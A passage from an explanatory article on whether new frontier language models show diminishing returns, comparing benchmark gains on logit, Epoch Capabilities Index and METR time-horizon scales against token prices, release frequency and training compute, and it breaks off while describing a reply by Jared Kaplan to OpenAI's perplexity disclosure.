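# Are new frontier language models showing diminishing returns? Reading benchmark gains against price and cost

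## How models are scored and priced, and what "diminishing returns" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known in the field as laboratories, build the most capable ones. A frontier model is one that performs at or near the best level available when it comes out. A laboratory's flagship is the most capable model it currently offers for general use. New flagships now appear several times a year, each with test scores and a price list, and people disagree about whether the scores still rise fast enough to be worth the money. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use "diminishing returns" for several different quantities.

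Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the company's 2026 flagship models, follows the usual pattern. It lists scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many academic disciplines, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### Tokens, training and use

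A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token in English, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens.

Language models require computation at two stages, training and use. During training, the laboratory runs a vast quantity of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make those predictions better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, calculate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number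 of training tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The laboratory pays for training once, before it has sold anything. Using the model, which engineers call inference, requires new computation for every customer request, and the customer pays for it by the token.

Providers charge separately for input, which is everything the customer sends (instructions, documents, the question), and output, which is everything the model generates. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and those of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as $2 and $10. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra. For all three models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. OpenAI calculates the charge for a request by multiplying the number of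 tokens of each type by the rate for that type and adding the results. Cached input, which is text the provider has stored from an earlier request, has a third, lower rate.

Customers may never see much of the output they pay for. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the provider bills those steps as output even when it hides them. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, puts the number of hidden tokens at a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, depending on the problem. Customers can adjust the amount of reasoning with an "effort" setting. In the guide's sample usage record, the request contains 75 input tokens and the response 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, a request of that size would cost about 4.8 cents, with the visible answer of some 120 words accounting for less than 0.7 cents. A model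 with a lower price per token can therefore cost more to use if it writes more tokens to reach the same result, as OpenAI warns its customers.

Models are scored on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right. MMLU, for years the standard benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs that users have reported in software projects. According to results compiled in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 91.8% in late 2024.

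### Four quantities under one phrase

"Returns" are a gain divided by something, and people divide by four different things.

The simplest measure is the gain per release, which a launch table shows by comparing the new flagship with the old one. This gain depends partly on how often laboratories choose to release models. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an Arabic article on why new models keep coming, reports that Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September. Many of these were cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing flagship, and the interval between wholly new ones hardly changed. If Anthropic's models had improved at a constant rate over the year, the faster schedule alone would have cut the average gain per release by more than two-fifths. Gregory Lewis makes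 the same point with a thought experiment in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), an essay on measuring AI progress. A laboratory with one much stronger model could release it in a single jump or split the same improvement into a hundred small upgrades.

Gain per year avoids this problem because a year has a fixed length, but it doesn't account for effort. A laboratory might keep up a steady yearly gain only by spending several times more on each new training run.

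To detect that, one can divide the gain by training compute. Training runs grow by multiples, so researchers generally ask how much scores improve with a tenfold increase in compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used "diminishing returns" in this sense in a summary from before 2025. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%, but a budget of $1 billion would raise it to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. Record pass rates had already exceeded those projections because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The projections held everything fixed except the size of the training run. This isolates the effect of size, as the measure is meant to do, but makes it a poor forecast of the results users will eventually see.

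The last way to measure returns is to divide the gain by the money spent on using a model. A customer can spend more by switching to a more expensive model or by letting the current one write more tokens before it answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies the second option. It measures the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in total tokens, and labels anything under one point "weak remaining growth". The calculation doesn't use the model's training cost or release date.

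These quantities can move in different directions for the same models. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Gain, A to B | Gain, B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40% | 60% | 70% | 20 points per release | 10 points per release |
| Release date | January 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | 20 points per year | 20 points per year |
| Training compute (A = 1) | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 points per tenfold increase | 10 points per tenfold increase |
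| Cost per task | $1 | $2 | $4 | 20 points per extra dollar | 5 points per extra dollar |

Whether these models show diminishing returns depends on what the gain is measured against. The gain from B to C was half the gain from A to B, but the gain per year was the same because C arrived after six months instead of twelve. The gain relative to training compute was also the same in both steps. However, a customer who moved from B to C got a quarter as much improvement for each extra dollar as one who moved from A to B.

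### Why percentages are a poor ruler

Every gain in the table is in percentage points, but the same gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when its score is already high. A model that goes from 50% to 55% on a benchmark cuts its failures from 50 tasks in a hundred to 45, a reduction of a tenth. Going from 90% to 95% cuts them from ten to five, a reduction of half. On MMLU, the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was only 5.4 points, but the share of wrong answers fell from 13.6% to 8.2%, a drop of about 40%.

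A common remedy is to convert each score into odds and then take the logarithm. If p is the score as a fraction, the odds of success are p/(1−p), and the logit is

logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)).

A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. The logit is 0.20 for 55%, 2.20 for 90%, and 2.94 for 95%. Going from 50% to 55% therefore adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds about 0.75, nearly four times as much. The scale is symmetrical, so going from 5% to 10% also adds about 0.75, although it removes only about a twentieth of the errors. The odds of success roughly double in both of these larger steps. For the invented models, the steady yearly gain becomes a slightly rising one when measured in logits, from 0.81 a year between A and B to 0.88 a year between B and C.

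The choice of scale also changes what a slowdown looks like. Suppose a model family starts at a score of 5% and improves by one logit a year. Its scores in the following years will be about 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On a percentage chart, these scores form an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which flattens towards the top. A reader who saw only the last three points might conclude that progress was running out.

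The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, from the spring of 2026, criticizes the exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had fitted to four benchmark charts. The post correctly objects that such curves must soon pass 100%, which no score can do, and that an S-shaped curve makes more sense. But it also treats the flattening as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. The charts cannot support that, because the 100% ceiling would flatten the curve in any case. Lewis makes the general point that slowing scores on a benchmark near its maximum do not prove that progress has stalled.

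Guessing also distorts scores at the bottom of the range. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 25% may reflect no knowledge. Mertens and colleagues adjust for guessing in their charts of the best scores over time. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the range between the guessing rate and 100%. On a four-option test, this turns a raw score of 55% into 40%, and changes its logit from 0.20 to −0.41.

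The logit also has limits. Statisticians use the logistic curve largely by convention, and Lewis points out that curves of other shapes can fit benchmark data just as well while spacing the models differently. A deeper objection is that the odds of answering questions correctly are not the same as ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, their odds of success differ by a factor of 2.25, but nobody would say that the first is 2.25 times as good at maths. Any such conversion keeps the pupils in the same order but can change the size of the gap between them. The same caution applies to combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which the research institute Epoch AI fits logistic curves to merge many benchmarks into one score per model. Still, the logit removes one known distortion, so a claim of shrinking gains based on percentages near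 the ceiling should at least still hold after the conversion before anyone acts on it.

### Who is asking

Forecasters, buyers and investors all ask about diminishing returns, but the gain per release shown in launch tables is a poor measure for all three.

To predict what models will be able to do, a forecaster needs the gain per year, measured on a scale without a ceiling. Kaliaperumal did this by fitting a straight line to the logits of 14 SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026. The slope implies that the odds of solving a task multiplied by about 5.8 each year. A straight line gives a single rate for the whole period, so a forecaster who suspects the pace has changed has to fit the earlier and later scores separately. Anyone projecting further ahead will also want the gain per unit of training compute, in case laboratories cannot keep enlarging their training runs.

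Buyers can ignore training compute. Shagun Ohri, who runs the AI infrastructure company Thundercat, told Mint in *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* (2026) that for each new release, the firm asks which capability became materially better and whether that improves its own work. Of the four quantities, Ohri needs the gain per dollar spent using the model, measured on Thundercat's tasks and counting the whole bill. An error rate is often more useful here than a logit. If an employee has to correct every failure, raising the success rate from 90% to 95% halves the corrections, and the firm can compare the wages saved with the higher bill.

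For investors in a laboratory, the natural measure is gain per unit of training compute, since their money pays for the training runs. They then have to ask what customers will pay for the gain. According to The Jakarta Post's *Why business leaders are souring on AI* (2026), an opinion piece, companies now spend twice as much on language models as in 2025, although a token costs less than a tenth of what it did three years ago. Investors and buyers have different interests here, because this spending is revenue for the laboratory's shareholders but a growing expense that the companies using the models have to justify. Lewis considers money perhaps the least bad measure available, but cautions that a customer's willingness to pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to that customer and may be a poor guide to how much more capable the model has become.

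## Measuring the step from one flagship to the next

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only while their scores are well above zero and well below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now pass through that range too quickly for one benchmark to reveal a long-run trend. The paper therefore combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale and places about 200 models on it. Epoch AI keeps a public version of that scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

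### From many benchmarks to one number

The ECI is based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had taken different exams. Suppose one pupil gets 60% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. Their marks alone don't show how far apart they are in ability. But if a third pupil takes both exams and gets 90% on the first and 50% on the second, the examiner has some idea of how much harder the second is. With enough pupils who take more than one exam, the examiner can estimate every pupil's ability and every exam's difficulty together. The ECI applies this method to models and benchmarks instead of pupils and exams.

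Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula is the logistic curve again, and converting the score to a logit gives

logit(expected score) = α(C − D).

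One extra point of capability therefore adds the same number of logits, set by the benchmark's slope, wherever the model starts. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems solved by writing code) with a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Slopes differ partly because some benchmarks have questions that vary more in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard responds sharply to small differences in ability, but only within a narrow band. A test with more varied questions covers a broader range but is noisier, because it has fewer questions at each level.

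Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation does not use release dates, training compute or the name of the laboratory, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

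### What a point means

The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch shifts and stretches it until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. One point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so it would be wrong to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale has no maximum. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, but only as the index measures it. Other things people care about can grow at a different rate.

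Under the formula, a small capability gain of two points should raise a model's score in a launch table from 50% to about 60% on ARC-AGI and from 50% to 54% on WeirdML. If the model already scored 95% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the same gain would raise its score to just under 97%.

### Fourteen points a year, two points at a time

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the index, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Each line uses only the models that had the highest score in their group when they came out. The line for the 13 reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, rises by 14 points a year. The line for the 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

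Epoch sorted the models mostly by date. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. This misclassifies a few later models, such as GPT-4.1, but none of them set a record, so they don't affect the line.

The reasoning records were as follows.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain on previous record | Days since previous record |
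|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | 136.64 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
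| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The twelve steps between reasoning records add up to 25.84 points, an average of about 2.2 points each. The non-reasoning records rose from 126.19 to 137.63 in nine steps, an average of about 1.3 points each. Reasoning records also came more often, every 53 days on average compared with every 80, so the yearly rates differ more than the step sizes do.

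More frequent releases can make progress look slower while it is getting faster. The average step between records fell from 2.3 points between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro to 2.0 between GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. But the average wait between records also fell, from 65 days to 41, so the yearly rate rose from about 13 points to about 18. GPT-5 Pro was a rather weak record, so starting the second period there makes the later rate look higher. Dividing the series at Gemini 3 Pro instead gives yearly rates of 13.9 and 16.9, still with smaller steps in the later period.

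Customers who stay with one laboratory can be misled in the same way. Anthropic's Opus line gained 18.6 points between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, or nearly 16 a year. But Opus 4.7 scored only 0.95 points more than Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier, which is a rate of 5 points a year. A customer who compared only those two models might have concluded that the line's progress was slowing.

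Most single steps are also too small to measure reliably. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 158.95 to 164.88 and Claude Fable 5's from 159.33 to 165.76. The 0.77-point gain between them is about an eighth of the width of either interval. Of the twelve steps in the table, only the first, from o1-mini to o1, is between models whose intervals don't overlap. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good. The intervals widen with distance from the two fixed models, and neighbouring models probably share much of that uncertainty, so Epoch may know the gap between them more precisely than either score. Even so, a gain of less than a point is too small to show which of the two models is better.

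This much uncertainty also limits how soon anyone could notice a real slowdown. Epoch's September analysis includes a 90% prediction interval for the next record on any given date, which allows for errors in the scores and the scatter of records around the line. If the pace had halved in June 2026, a model exactly on the new, slower line would not have dropped below that interval until mid-December. A doubling of the pace would show up sooner, and in simulated data Ho and colleagues could reliably detect one within two to three months.

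### The models of November 2026

The best score did not appear to rise for the rest of the summer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, but neither scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in the September estimates. By the end of August, the best score was more than two points below Epoch's trend line.

New models began setting records again in the autumn. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, of 11 November 2026 listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra drew about level with Fable 5.2 later that month. The blogger Zvi described the two as matched on the index in *AI #195*, and Epoch's Hong (2026) also put them at the top of it in *How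 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, more than twice the average step. Among the records in the table, only o1 made a larger jump. The September line, extended to 12 November, predicts a score of 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is near the top of that interval. If the trend still held, about one record in twenty should score above the interval, so Fable 5.2 is some evidence of a faster pace, but one model is not enough to confirm it.

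The comparison is less exact than it looks, because scores change after publication. Epoch recalculates the index when it adds models or test results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In July, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reported Epoch's scores as 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By 1 September, Opus 5 had risen to 161.6 and Fable 5 to 162.5, putting both ahead of Sol at 161.1. Those revisions of roughly 2.5 and 1.5 points are about as large as an average step between records.

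GPT-6 Astra's rise from 166 to 169 may be another revision of this kind. New test results or a change of method could have caused it. The September analysis estimated uncertainty from 500 resampled datasets, while Epoch's current documentation describes a Bayesian fit. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point increase, the score to compare with the September projection is about 171, which is still above the central line but well inside the interval. With or without that adjustment, the latest flagships' scores show no sign that yearly gains on the index are shrinking.

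### Did progress speed up, and when?

The gap between 14 points and 6 suggests that reasoning models changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested that idea on four measures. Two were the ECI and the time horizon, a measure of task length from the research organisation METR. Epoch built the other two itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from the second version of WeirdML.

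For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the later data. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used one straight line for reasoning models and a second for the others, and the remaining six included exponential and hyperbolic curves. Epoch then added one more observation to the early data, fitted the curves again and repeated the test until the data ran out. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is a stricter test than measuring how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

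The two separate lines gave the best predictions across the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. To check that frequent releases were not causing the effect, Epoch repeated the analysis with scores filled in for every day between records, and the broad conclusion held. However, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the study supports a faster pace but does not establish the exact shape of the trend.

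WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its scores best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions under which laboratories have recently trained them. Epoch also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence.

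In this study, Epoch allowed most of the curved candidates to bend upwards but not downwards, and only the candidates made of two straight segments could represent a slowdown. The study was therefore a good test of whether progress had accelerated, but a weaker test of whether it had begun to flatten gradually.

The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend and estimated the bend's date from the data. The best fit put it in April 2024, with the rate rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval for the bend ended on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

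Part of the discrepancy may come from the shape of the line. On the September 2026 figures, the reasoning line begins almost five points above the non-reasoning line. A continuous line cannot jump, so it can only approximate that gap by starting to climb early. But the non-reasoning records also suggest an earlier change. GPT-4 kept its lead for nearly a year, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.32 points. A straight line through the nine records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 11 points a year, much closer to 14 than to 6. Starting after the quiet year favours a steeper slope, and nine records in twelve months are not many. Still, the average of 6 points a year combines a long standstill with a fast recovery, so it would be a mistake to credit reasoning models with the whole difference.

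### A second ruler: METR's time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures length by timing skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. A model with a time horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

The METR results that Epoch AI used in its earlier analysis run to November 2025. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September 2024, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the series, reached 289 minutes. The horizon doubled about every nine months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and about every four months between o1-preview and Opus 4.5.

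That last rate depends heavily on Opus 4.5, whose horizon is uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty. If the series ends instead with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days earlier and which had a horizon of 162 minutes, the doubling time is five months. Both doubling times are much shorter than nine months, so the METR results, like the ECI, suggest that models improved faster after September 2024 than before. When Epoch estimated the date of the change from the data, it found a smaller acceleration in METR's results than in the ECI, 40% instead of 90%, and placed it in October 2024. The series ends too early to show whether the faster pace continued through 2026.

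When Epoch launched the index, it noted that five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the METR horizon. At that rate, a year's gain of 14 points would multiply the length of task a model can handle by about seven. But the conversion is loose. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, the ECI rose by nearly 13 points while the horizon only doubled, from 19 minutes to 39. From o1 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 7 points while the horizon grew three and a half times, or about four points per doubling. A forecaster who converts an ECI projection into hours of work could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more within a year.

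### How much depends on the scale

The ECI's spacing, like the logit's, depends on the choice of curve, and a different curve could fit the same results equally well but give different yearly rates. This affects the comparison between 14 and 6 points because the two groups of models occupy almost separate parts of the scale. The non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 and the reasoning records from 137 to 162. Comparing their rates assumes that a point near 130 represents as much progress as a point near 150, which the index alone cannot prove.

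METR's results make it less likely that the ECI's spacing produced the acceleration, because the time a task takes a human does not depend on the difficulty of any benchmark. Plotting the logarithm of that time is also a choice, but plotting plain minutes would make the acceleration look larger. Likewise, someone who accepts the ECI's ordering of the models but believes that progress has slowed must argue that points near the top are worth less than points lower down. That could be true, but the argument needs evidence from outside the index, such as performance in real work. Hong found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee on its own work tasks, which is a reason to look for such evidence.

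Another objection is that the acceleration may be limited to certain subjects. Epoch acknowledges that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, because a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way in work that is harder to check, such as writing a persuasive brief or judging a business plan. METR's tasks cannot settle this, because they also come largely from software. The faster pace may not extend even to all programming, since scores on WeirdML, a programming test, showed no acceleration.

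Given this objection, forecasters should read the 14 points as a rate for the kinds of task that laboratories can check and train for. Buyers have a more immediate problem, because the combined score can hide a decline in a particular skill. Lee also reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A software firm that switched to Astra because of the overall score would have moved to the weaker model for software engineering.

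## Testing the claim that larger training runs have stopped paying off

Scores on the ECI can rise steadily each year even while the cost of training multiplies. Many people who say that AI has "hit a wall" have this rising cost in mind, and claim that laboratories get less and less in return for larger training runs.

### What the scaling law predicts

Laboratories train a model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. During post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, today largely through reinforcement learning. The debate about size began with pretraining, where researchers measure success by the loss. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually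 came next in a text, calculate the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39, so a lower loss is better.

A scaling law is an empirical rule that relates the loss to the size of the training run. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version whose constants come from earlier experiments:

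loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the training compute. The 1.7 is a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. The other term is the avoidable loss, which shrinks as a power of compute. Putting four sizes of training run into the formula gives the following values. The last column is the probability that, if the model gave it to every correct token, would produce the same loss.

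| Training compute (operations) | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Equivalent probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.291 | 1.991 | 13.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 14.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 16.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes nearly 90 times as much compute. Each equal reduction in total loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations lowers the loss by 0.061. Lowering it by another 0.061 would take about 37 times as much compute, or 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

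Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so a laboratory that sees them at the predicted rate has no reason to think anything has gone wrong. The claim that scaling has stopped working must mean either that large models have higher loss than the laws predict, or that the small reductions in loss they still predict no longer bring useful abilities.

### Separating compute from software

To connect training compute with what models can do, Ho and colleagues related it to the capability scores in their own paper, the forerunners of the ECI. The idea can be written as

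capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + s × (years elapsed).

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and s is the yearly gain at a fixed amount of compute, which the paper credits to better software (algorithms and training methods). Each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10^(s/b). Epoch AI, summarising the paper, puts this reduction at about sixfold, so s/b is about 0.78.

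Epoch also reports that the frontier advanced by 0.6 units a year on the paper's scale, as much as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is 12.4 points on the current ECI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path to superintelligent AI, says the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or 0.60 powers of ten. Adding the 0.78 from software gives 1.38 powers of ten a year. Dividing 12.4 by 1.38 gives a rough value for b, so a tenfold increase in training compute should add about nine points. On these figures, software accounts for slightly more than half of the yearly progress.

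The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, and so is everything derived from it. As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they call this method quite unreliable. One problem is that models released close together can produce extreme yearly rates. If a laboratory matches a rival's model a month later with a fifth of the compute, the yearly rate is 5¹², or about 244 million. At the low end of the range, a tenfold increase in compute would add nearly 14 ECI points, and at the high end only about four.

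Other estimates vary just as widely. Gundlach and colleagues rely on an older one, 2.8-fold a year. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports a weighted mean of 44-fold in one version of its analysis. That post is about catching up, which means reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Savings are likely to be larger there than at the frontier, because the follower knows the goal is attainable and often knows how the leader attained it.

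Another problem is that the equation treats compute and software as separate contributions. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In one of the essay's invented examples, a design that activates only part of the model for each token saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that had never scaled up would have gained little from it. Some of the sixfold gain that the fit attributes to software may therefore be a return on larger training runs.

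### How the claim arose

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg published similar accounts of several laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

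GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a muted reception. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a Second Thoughts essay on the future of AI, was drafted a couple of weeks before the launch. It reports that the launch gave no reason to change what the draft said, and that this "says something about how uneventful GPT-5 is". The essay added one point after the launch, about GPT-5's difficulty in deciding which questions needed careful thought.

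That same month, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, drew a general argument from these episodes in a New Yorker essay, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Newport argued that larger pretraining runs stopped producing great leaps after GPT-4, so the companies turned to post-training. He saw post-training as a way to refine existing models that could not be expected to produce similar leaps, and GPT-5 as the disappointing result.

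### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about two points above the 135.6 that Epoch's line for non-reasoning models gives for its release date. The steeper line that starts from Claude 3 Opus, after GPT-4's long lead, gives 137.3. The 90% interval for GPT-4.5's score begins at 134.9, below both lines. These results are consistent with GPT-4.5 being about as good as earlier non-reasoning models suggested it would be.

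The line for reasoning models gives 143.8 for the same date, six points higher. This gap is too large to be noise, since GPT-4.5's interval ends at 139.4 and the interval for o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, starts at 140.9. At 14 points a year, GPT-4.5 was more than five months behind the reasoning models at release. People who compared it with o1 had good reason to be disappointed, but they were comparing two training methods.

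GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the reasoning line gives 150.1. This match is partly circular because Epoch fitted the line to GPT-5 and twelve other models, most of which came out later. A fairer test fits a straight line to only the five reasoning records before GPT-5. Extended to August 2025, that line gives 150.5, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on the earlier trend.

GPT-5 seemed so uneventful because users had already received most of its gain over GPT-4 through o1 and o3. The name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, and GPT-5 scores almost 24 points higher on the index. But it scores only three points higher than o3, which was less than four months old when GPT-5 came out.

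GPT-5 was also a poor test of Newport's first claim. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are for OpenAI's own evaluation set and cannot be compared with the losses in the table above. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception. If GPT-5's pretraining was hardly stronger than GPT-4's, its reception is weak evidence about what stronger pretraining can achieve.

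In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous. A Chinese news report on the reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

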